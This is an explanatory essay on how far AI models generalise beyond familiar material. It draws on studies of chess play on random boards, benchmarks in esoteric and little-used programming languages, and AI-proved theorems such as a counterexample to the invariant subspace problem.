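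Stronger chess players recall random positions only slightly better than weaker players do. Players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 92% of the time. Gobet and Simon found that players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones.

Chunking theory can explain the extra piece. A random board sometimes contains a familiar arrangement by accident, and masters notice more of these because they know more arrangements. Gobet and Simon's computer simulation of chunking also recalled more of a random board as it learned more chunks. They considered whether masters guess more often, but in their experiments masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. That difference could have been chance.

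Experts outside chess also tend to recall shuffled material from their field better than less skilled people do. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples with a total of 903 participants, including programmers recalling shuffled lines of code and musicians recalling shuffled notes. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some weak results seemed to be missing from the published studies, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.29.

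### Specialists outside their openings

The recall experiments test memory for a board, so they don't show how well a master would choose moves on a scrambled one. A study of openings, the first moves of a game, comes closer to testing this. Players specialise in a few openings and study them in depth. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) estimated from 76,562 games that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, although the figure depends on assumptions about how many good replies each position allows.

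Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, gave expert players positions from openings inside and outside their specialty. On their own openings, players recalled positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation (200 Elo points) stronger. A grandmaster playing an opening outside their specialty would therefore play roughly like a master.

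In familiar openings the players considered a few moves and looked far ahead, while in unfamiliar ones they considered more moves but didn't look as far. Unfamiliarity made them weaker and less efficient, but they were still expert players. These were normal chess positions, though, so many of the players' chunks would still have been useful.

### Language models on three kinds of board

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how much language models depend on familiar positions. They made three sets of 500 boards:

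- Common boards had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games by players rated 2200 or higher. They were all opening positions.
- Near-familiar boards came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position. The researchers discarded any that were in the database.
- Random boards had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They obeyed basic rules, such as having no pawns on the last row, but few could have come from a real game.

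The models read each board as a line of text that listed the pieces row by row, and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then valued the position before and after the move, in hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a move was:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

Both values are from the perspective of the player making the move. If White is ahead by the equivalent of three pawns (300) and a careless move reduces the lead to 180, the loss is 120. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss far above 100 means it was a blunder. A single move can lose at most 1,000, and an illegal move also counts as a loss of 1,000.

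Two other players served as reference points. One picked legal moves at random. The other was Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, and it had two seconds for each move. Leela's average loss was 25, and it never made an illegal move.

Pleiss and colleagues ran the comparison across companies at each model's lowest reasoning setting, with these results for Google and Anthropic:

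| Model | Measure | Common | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. Without much reasoning, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did worse on average than the player who moved at random, except for GPT-5 on common boards. The random player had an advantage because it chose only from legal moves and so never took the 1,000-point penalty for an illegal one. When only legal moves are counted, GPT-5 lost 26 points per move on common boards, about a quarter of what random moves lost. On random boards, the three models' legal moves were no better than chance.

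### How the measure decides the result

GPT-5 allows users to set how much it reasons before answering, so Pleiss and colleagues tested it again with moderate reasoning. The average losses below are partly calculated from the percentage reductions they report:

| Boards | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 51 | 12 | 77% |
| Near-familiar | 493 | 72 | 85% |
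| Random | 846 | 299 | 65% |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the ratio of GPT-5's loss per move on random boards to its loss on common ones. This ratio was about 16 with minimal reasoning and about 25 with moderate reasoning. By this measure, reasoning made the model depend more on familiar positions. But the loss per move fell by about 550 points on random boards and only 40 on common ones, so in points, reasoning helped more on the unfamiliar boards.

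Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio is limited because no move can lose more than 1,000 points. At the minimal setting, the loss on common boards was 51, so the ratio had little room to grow and could not have exceeded about 19 however badly GPT-5 played. At the moderate setting, the loss on common boards fell to 12, which raised the possible maximum to about 85.

Illegal moves also affect the gap between common and random boards. Each answer gave the move in two notations, and Pleiss and colleagues report results from the second one separately. Counting only legal moves in that notation, GPT-5's loss fell with more reasoning from 26 to 9 on common boards and from 537 to 186 on random boards. The ratio was about 20 at both reasoning settings. The comparison is imperfect because with more reasoning GPT-5 found legal moves on boards where it had previously failed, and those boards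 may be harder. Still, the gap seems to widen because of how the score treats illegal moves.

A third measure divides the percentage reduction by the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that the model used. GPT-5 used an average of about 3,400 tokens on a common board and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues calculate a gain of 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on common boards and 3.8% on random boards, and take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. But even a 100% reduction, meaning perfect play on every random board, would be only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, so common boards would have scored higher however well GPT-5 played on random ones. The figure shows that GPT-5 needed to write far more on unfamiliar boards, much as o1 did on the rarer ciphers, and as people do when they search more widely outside their openings.

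The reasoning setting also affects how much models appear to have improved. The loss on random boards fell by only about 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but raising GPT-5's reasoning to moderate cut it by another 65%.

### Why illegal moves matter more than weak ones

A weak move on a random board is hard to interpret because the board may be harder as well as less familiar, with pieces under attack everywhere and only one safe move among many disastrous ones. Even Leela, an excellent player, had an average loss that ranged from 4 on its best set to 54 on its worst. That range doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, because Leela learned from its own games and random boards would be unfamiliar to it too.

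Counting illegal moves avoids much of this problem. Whether a move is legal depends on a short list of rules that are the same on every board, and checking them takes no judgement about who is winning. A person who knows the rules might need longer on a strange board but should still be able to find a legal move. If a model follows the rules in openings and breaks them elsewhere, it is probably relying on its familiarity with certain positions rather than applying the rules.

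In one random position that Pleiss and colleagues describe, White's king was in check (under attack) and White had a pawn one step from promotion. The best option was to move the king out of check. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, which is normally an excellent move but was illegal here because it left the king under attack. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also ignored the check. With moderate reasoning, it responded to the check with a legal capture, but this was a terrible move that lost 992 points.

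Check explains most of the illegal moves. The side to move was in check on 54% of the random boards and 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must deal with the threat, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. A model that failed to account for check would therefore do well on common boards and badly on random ones, even if it could move every piece correctly. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not.

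So the rules were the same, but the rule about check applied far more often on the random boards. This weakens the argument from illegal moves but doesn't defeat it. Among boards with no check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on near-familiar boards to 51.7% on random ones, and the rate also rose for every other model that made illegal moves on both sets. A model that overlooks a check is also failing to apply a rule that every beginner learns.

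The near-familiar boards may be more informative, because they had almost as many pieces as the common boards and the side to move was in check on only 3.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of illegal moves still rose from almost zero to 8.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 2.2% to 17.0%. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves on any of the 500 boards. At least that model could follow the rules in positions missing from the master database, as long as the boards looked something like ordinary chess.

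### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Pleiss and colleagues tested Claude and Gemini only with little or no reasoning. GPT-5's improvement suggests that both would do better with more. The companies' lowest settings may also allow different amounts of reasoning, so small differences between the models mean little.

The answer format hurt Claude in particular. The prompt asked for a short structured answer with no other text, and Claude's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Claude hit the limit 201 times, 200 of them on random boards, and each time it had started reasoning in prose despite the instructions. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers its illegal-move rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%. Neither rate is a clean estimate of Claude's chess ability, because the first counts some answers as illegal moves when they never reached a move, and the second may leave out the hardest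 boards. But even the lower rate is far above 2.2%, so formatting doesn't explain the whole difference.

Some of the failures may also have come from misreading where the pieces were. The text describing a common opening probably appears many times on the web, while the text for a random board is an unusual string of letters and numbers that a model may split up differently. Pleiss and colleagues checked that their findings held in both move notations, but they did not try other ways of describing the board.

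Nobody gave the same 1,500 boards to people. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. Unfamiliar piece symbols slowed them down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. This gives some support to the idea that people can follow the rules in unfamiliar settings, but spotting one kind of attack is easier than choosing a legal move on a crowded random board. People also get to see the board, so a fair comparison might give them the same line of text and ask for a move without letting them draw anything.

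Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary familiarity on its own, since random boards also differ in the number of pieces, the number of legal moves and the kind of tactics they require. They suggest testing rare positions that could occur in a real game and match common ones in these respects. This would be like comparing a cipher shift of 2 with shifts of 1 and 3.

### Models trained only on chess

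As with ciphers, researchers who train their own models don't have to guess what was in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's best move. They excluded every position with pieces that could only have come from promoting a pawn, such as a third white queen. The model answered without writing out any working.

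On familiar positions, every move the model made was legal. On boards with extra promoted pieces, or with the back-row pieces in an unusual starting order, between 96% and 99.6% of its moves were legal. The team also made extreme boards on which White had up to 15 knights, and 90.2% of the model's moves on those were legal. The extreme boards were easy in one way, because Black had only a king and could never put White in check. But the results show that a model can learn the rules of chess well enough to apply them far from its training data, even without reasoning step by step.

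The model's skill at choosing moves carried over less well than its grasp of the rules. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 56% of ordinary test positions but only about 30% of those with extra promoted pieces. The drop was much smaller on puzzles, from 71% on ordinary ones to 68% on those with extra promoted pieces. A puzzle usually has one clearly best move, while other positions may have several good ones, so some of the first drop could come from the model choosing a different but equally good move.

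In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) found a model that fared much worse. Tang trained versions of a small, 25-million-parameter model on different collections of chess positions and tested them on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on 13 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on about 55,000 positions from games between chess engines.

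Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kinds of position in the training data. That may be partly right, but the first version also had more than 240 times as many positions and trained for much longer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of practicing on the wrong kind of position from the effect of too little practice. A fair test would train one copy on puzzle positions and another on an equal number of game positions. Mészáros and colleagues used a much larger collection, and their results suggest that with enough varied games, a model can learn rules that hold on boards unlike any in its training.

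### Newer models in ordinary games

The models of late 2026 rarely break the rules in full games. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online table of results against chess programs and other models, reports that the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt was 99.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning, 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra with high reasoning and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with high reasoning. Some of these figures come from few games, only 11 for Fable 5.2.

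Full games are a fair but limited test of how models handle unfamiliar positions. When Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games with strong moves, the positions soon stopped appearing in the master database, so a model playing a whole game has to apply the rules on many boards it has probably never seen. But these boards still come from normal openings, and the side to move is seldom in check. High scores in these games therefore don't show that the newest models would handle random boards, though they would probably do far better than the models in the 2026 comparison, given GPT-5's improvement with moderate reasoning.

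The same table gives GPT-5 a rating of 201 in ordinary play with minimal reasoning, below the 400 assigned to a program that moves at random. With medium reasoning, its rating rose to 1085 and its share of legal moves rose from 91.9% to 100%.

More training on chess also helps. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model that learned from the results of searching through possible moves. Over seven rounds of this training, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697. It finished more than 600 points above OpenAI's GPT Sol and more than 450 above Google's Gemini, although both used high reasoning effort.

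A model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it plays chess. In the online table, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, has a rating of 1643 and made legal moves 99.6% of the time. GPT-4, which is better at most tasks, has a rating of 6, and the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo made legal moves only 47.8% of the time. Since the two GPT-3.5 models share a name and a generation, the large difference between them probably comes from what OpenAI trained them on, or from how well each could use its knowledge of chess in the test's format.

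## Programming in languages with little public code

Random chess boards differ from ordinary ones in difficulty as well as familiarity. Programming allows a comparison on the same problem, which people can solve in a language that millions use or in one that almost nobody uses.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave leading models 80 short problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments rather than for practical work. The 20 easiest problems include adding two integers and reversing a string of letters. The 20 hardest are standard exercises, such as converting Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct.

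The table shows how many repositories (shared collections of code) on the website GitHub carried a tag for each language in May 2026, and the best score by any model:

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code with words and named variables | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | Ordinary code with words and named variables | 648,084 | 100% |
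| Brainfuck | A string of eight punctuation marks | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the five esoteric languages, solving 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98. In these languages, no model solved any problem outside the easiest 20, even though every prompt included a manual of roughly 80 to 140 lines. All five can, in principle, express any computation that Python can.

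### The same program in Python and Brainfuck

In Python, a program that prints the letter A is `print("A")`. In Brainfuck, it could be:

```
++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 and starts at 0, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has eight symbols:

- `+` adds 1 to the current cell and `-` subtracts 1.
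- `>` moves the pointer one cell to the right and `<` moves it one cell to the left.
- `[` and `]` repeat the symbols between them until the current cell is 0.
- `.` prints the character whose code is in the current cell, and `,` reads one character of input.

The code for a capital A is 65. The first eight plus signs set the first cell to 8. Each pass through the brackets adds 8 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first, so after eight passes the second cell holds 64. The last three symbols move to that cell, add 1 and print the result.

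Adding two integers takes one line of Python but is much more awkward in Brainfuck. The input "12 7" arrives as four characters, with the codes 49, 50, 32 and 55, and the program has to read the first two as a single number. It must also handle minus signs. One of the tests is 999 + 1, and no cell can hold a number as large as 1,000.

### Syntax errors and translation errors

Sharma and Chopra found that GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs ran, but many gave the wrong output. It usually had the right algorithm but made a mistake in translating it, such as leaving the pointer one cell off. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70% and 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and never ran. In Shakespeare, for instance, it wrote lines for characters it had not introduced.

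The researchers conclude that models fail to learn the syntax of the rarest languages, and fail at translation in languages they have seen a little more of. But Whitespace, which is in the first group, has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98, which is in the second, so repository counts don't separate the two groups. The Whitespace result may also be flawed, because GPT-5.4 kept adding visible text to its programs, and the interpreter (the software that runs them) rejected any program containing a visible character. Under the language's definition, which the researchers also give, an interpreter should ignore visible characters. But the stray text contained spaces, which count as code, so many of these programs would probably have failed anyway.

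Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely helped. The reported average gain was 0.8 percentage points, but the table of scores implies a smaller one, with 26 successes in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 with them. Some of the 31 may have been copied from the prompt, because an appendix lists the examples as three easy problems from the benchmark.

Their explanation is that examples mostly help a model use what it already knows. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which is derived from Python, so a model can fall back on its knowledge of Python, but it has no similarly related language to draw on for Brainfuck. The Brainfuck examples were also very simple. A program that prints "Hello World" shows what the symbols do, which the manual already covers, but not how to keep track of dozens of cells during a calculation.

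### When the models could run their code

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents worked through the 80 problems in order, kept their files from one problem to the next, and could test their code as often as they liked. They had three chances to submit each answer. The percentages solved were:

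| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems, up from at most 5 in the first study. Feedback alone doesn't explain the change, because the first study also tried showing models their errors and allowing up to five revisions. Better manuals may account for some of the improvement. The new Brainfuck manual listed ready-made patterns for copying and adding cells, and the new Shakespeare manual warned that "You are 72" is invalid, although a sample program in the first paper contains that line.

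The same six agents had performed much more similarly in ordinary programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly stopped writing Brainfuck directly and instead wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique called metaprogramming. Nothing in their instructions suggested this.

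Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and the longest was 115 characters. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the pointer, named groups of cells, and stored numbers as separate decimal digits. It used this library to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests, and reused the library on later problems. For Whitespace, it built a similar tool before attempting the first problem.

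When Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly, instead of writing Python programs to generate it, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Python itself was not essential. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 79 in Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55, respectively.

The ban on generators also took away the agents' access to the command line, which they might have used for other things, such as running scripts that tested their programs on many inputs. Losing those uses may explain part of the drop. A cleaner experiment would have kept the command line and rejected only generated code. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems, far more than the 5 it solved in the first study, so it could write a fair amount of Brainfuck by hand when it could test its work freely.

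The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. One version of the experiment gave them written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, which told them to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. Another version added a library of working helper code, with no solutions to any of the problems. The numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, were:

| Agent | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
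|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

With both the advice and the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 Befunge-98 problems to 64, and Sonnet 4.6 from 64 to 78, but Haiku 4.5 stayed at 4. The weaker agents seem to have been unable to build the tools the strategy required, since the advice alone should have been enough if they had only failed to think of the strategy. The Brainfuck library also handled much of the unfamiliar work, because it included code for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which many Brainfuck programs get wrong.

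### Whether this counts as generalisation

The generators turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Python is probably the language the models know best, and programmers often write code that produces other code. Converting a base-7 sum into base ten helps in the same way. The agents still had to write some correct Brainfuck, but only in short fragments, such as the one that copies a cell, which they could test once and reuse throughout a program of 24,500 characters.

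GPT-5.4's score should count in full as a measure of what an agent can do in a language it has rarely seen. Human programmers do something similar when they write in a convenient language and let a compiler produce the machine's instructions, and we still consider them able to program the machine.

The score is much weaker evidence against the distance claim because the agent had moved the task closer to its training data. The results for direct writing are more relevant, and the gap there remained large, with GPT-5.4 solving 29 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck and all 80 in Python.

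The agents also differed widely in their skill at finding a familiar version of a task. Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, so it could write useful Python, but it could not use Python to produce working Brainfuck even when it had the library. With more chances to run its code, Opus 4.6 solved more problems, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom.

Programming suits this strategy unusually well. The rules of Brainfuck fit on a page, an interpreter shows immediately whether a program works, and Python programs can be translated into it exactly. An agent drawing a floor plan has no comparable way to test whether the client will like it.

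### Rare languages and difficult ones

Esoteric languages are often difficult on purpose. *Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously* (2025) quotes a definition that includes languages designed "to be hard to program in". The low scores could therefore reflect difficulty as much as a lack of training data. Sharma and Chopra accept that both contribute, but argue in an appendix that the lack of data matters more.

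They point out that AI systems have done much harder things. Two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and another found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why models fail at adding two numbers.

However, Brainfuck is difficult in a different way from Olympiad mathematics, where a problem requires a good idea. A long Brainfuck program requires thousands of symbols in the right order, and small independent slips add up, as they do with the carries in long sums. Even with good ideas, a model that got each symbol right 99.9% of the time would complete a 5,000-symbol program correctly less than 1% of the time.

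The researchers also argue that models do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. But Rust is far more common and far easier to use than Brainfuck, so success in Rust doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. They cite an experiment in which models had to recognise a property of mathematical functions built up in layers. The models' scores fell from almost perfect with 2 layers to about 0.2 out of 1 with 100. The researchers contrast this gradual decline with the sudden drop to 0% on all but the easiest problems in esoteric languages. Yet the experiment shows that length and complexity can sharply reduce a model's performance even in standard mathematical notation.

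The later results with agents make rarity look less important. Brainfuck had the most public code of the four languages, but the six agents solved only 35% of its problems on average, compared with 84% in Whitespace, where the models in the first study had scored zero. Tools helped more in some languages than in others, so these averages don't measure how well the agents could write each language directly. Still, the scores did not follow the amount of public code.

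Nobody measured how well human programmers do on the 80 problems either. One of the researchers solved most of them using the same manuals and an interpreter, which shows that the problems can be solved but not how hard people find them.

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their case would require inventing a language of matched complexity and training some models on more of it than others. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a simpler way to vary familiarity while keeping the rules fixed. Its tests swap the meanings of familiar symbols in a programming language, or replace the symbols with letters from a rarely used ancient script. The model is given the new definitions, so the language is less familiar but no more complicated.

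### Ordinary languages with little public code

Testing models in new languages designed for practical work is another way to separate rarity from difficulty. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated the same 227 hard tasks into nine ordinary languages and tested models on them. The nine include Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions appeared in 2024. The repository counts below cover all public repositories, so they cannot be compared with the tagged counts above.

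| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The models did well in moderately rare languages. o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Python, although Haskell has less than 1% as many repositories. Performance also depended on more than popularity. Across three sets of tasks and four models, scores were higher in Lua than in the more popular R in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because Lua is more like Python.

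Gleam and MoonBit weren't designed to be awkward, so that can't explain why the models' performance collapsed in them. Most of the failed programs in these languages had syntax errors, while in the more established languages syntax errors usually caused fewer than 10% of failures. The models managed a few very simple tasks by using syntax from other languages. For example, a line that multiplies three numbers looks the same in MoonBit as in several popular languages.

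The models had no manual in these tests, though, and a human programmer who had never seen Gleam would also get its syntax wrong. The near-zero scores show that the models didn't know the languages, but leave open whether they could learn them.

Giagnorio and colleagues also came close to the controlled experiment that the esoteric benchmark lacked. They continued pretraining two open models on the small amount of Gleam and MoonBit code they could collect, along with the official documentation. Scores on the hard tasks rose to nearly 15%, compared with at most 1.1% without this training. A further step that restored the models' ability to follow instructions raised the scores above 25%. The difficulty of the languages had not changed, so the gain is good evidence that data density matters.

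Models can also learn a good deal about a new language while they work. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested three models on 155 problems in Cangjie, a practical language that Huawei released in 2024. The percentages solved were:

| Model | No help | Searching the manual | Searching the manual and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
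| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5 made a similarly large gain in Idris, a little-used functional language. It solved 22 of 56 exercises unaided and 54 after receiving error messages and failed tests (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*). In Python, it solved 45 of 50 exercises without that feedback.

The effect of a language's rarity also depends on the task. Form is a specialised language for manipulating algebraic formulas. Without documentation, none of the models in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks that relied on Form's own idioms. On 32 self-contained tasks closer to general programming, the best model completed 46.9%. It must have seen some Form in training to do that, but apparently not enough to learn the idioms.

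The Cangjie results suggest that rarity is only part of the reason for the low scores in esoteric languages. Cangjie is new and has little public code, yet models solved about half or more of its problems when they could search the manual, even without running any code. In the esoteric languages, models given the manual solved at most 8.8% of the problems on their first attempts, even with worked examples. If a shortage of training data were the whole explanation, the manual should have helped much more with Brainfuck than it did, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and problems.

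## New theorems with no published answer to copy

In 2026 AI models proved hundreds of theorems that nobody had proved before. This is evidence against a simple view of jaggedness, in which a model succeeds only when the answer, or something very like it, is in its training data. The programming problems could not rule out that view, because people had already solved all of them before any model tried them. One of the new theorems is a particularly good test, because the most recent answers people had published were wrong.

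### What the invariant subspace problem asks

A linear operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space, in a way that respects addition and scaling. One such rule doubles all horizontal distances in a plane and leaves vertical distances unchanged. It tilts most lines through the origin, but every point on the horizontal line stays on that line. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. The origin by itself and the whole space are always invariant, so they count as trivial.

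Every operator on a space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two) and complex coordinates has a nontrivial invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that such an operator always has an eigenvector, an arrow that the operator only rescales, and that the line through it is invariant. Mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

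The problem concerns spaces with infinitely many dimensions. In the standard example, the Hilbert space ℓ², each point is an endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. The shift operator moves every entry one place along and puts a 0 at the front:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

This operator has no eigenvector. Suppose it multiplied some list by a number λ. If λ is not 0, comparing the first entries gives 0 = λx₁, so x₁ is 0. Comparing the second entries gives x₁ = λx₂, so x₂ is also 0, and so on down the list. If λ is 0, the shifted list is all zeros, so the original was too. But the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace, since they still begin with 0 after shifting.

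The question is whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. "Bounded" means the operator never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. "Closed" means that if lists in the subspace approach a limit, the subspace contains that limit too.

If the subspace did not have to be closed, the answer would be yes, and easy to prove. Take any list *x* that is not all zeros and apply the operator *T* repeatedly to get *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. The finite linear combinations of these lists form an invariant subspace, and a standard theorem shows that this subspace is not all of ℓ². But the combinations may come arbitrarily close to every point of ℓ², and then the only closed subspace that contains them is ℓ² itself. A counterexample is an operator for which this happens for every nonzero *x*.

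### The counterexample and how people checked it

In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace on certain Banach spaces, which have a notion of length but not necessarily of angle. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces, which have both. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper arguing that operators on a Hilbert space always have such a subspace. The paper had 13 pages and a single reference (Brownlowe, 2023, *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*). Charles Neville posted the same conclusion soon afterwards.

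On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper proving that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. An internal version of its model Claude had found a bounded operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The latest published answer before then was yes, so Claude could not have copied this result from it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks.

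Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such proofs, rebuilt it from the source files and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions and results, and none contained the placeholder Lean users write for a missing step.

A checking program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had asked. The auditors therefore expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, the proof stopped working, as it should, because the altered statement is false. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

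### How many problems, and of what kind

The invariant subspace problem is one of many open problems solved recently. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November while working with internal Claude models.

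Counterexamples are a minority of the models' results, even though a computer can try a great many candidates. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The mix was similar in OpenAI's October release of papers on 372 open problems, in which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples, or 21%. Most of the other results in that release prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

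The ranking favours problems that many papers discuss, so the count of 32 is weak evidence of how models would do on obscure ones. The count also leaves out failed attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so it had something to publish on about 9% of them.

### Distance of the answer, the methods and the subject

"Far from the training data" could mean at least three things here:

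- Distance of the answer: whether anyone has published the solution, or one very like it.
- Distance of the methods: whether the steps of the solution appear in published work, and whether anyone has used them on similar problems.
- Distance of the subject: how much text exists about the field as a whole.

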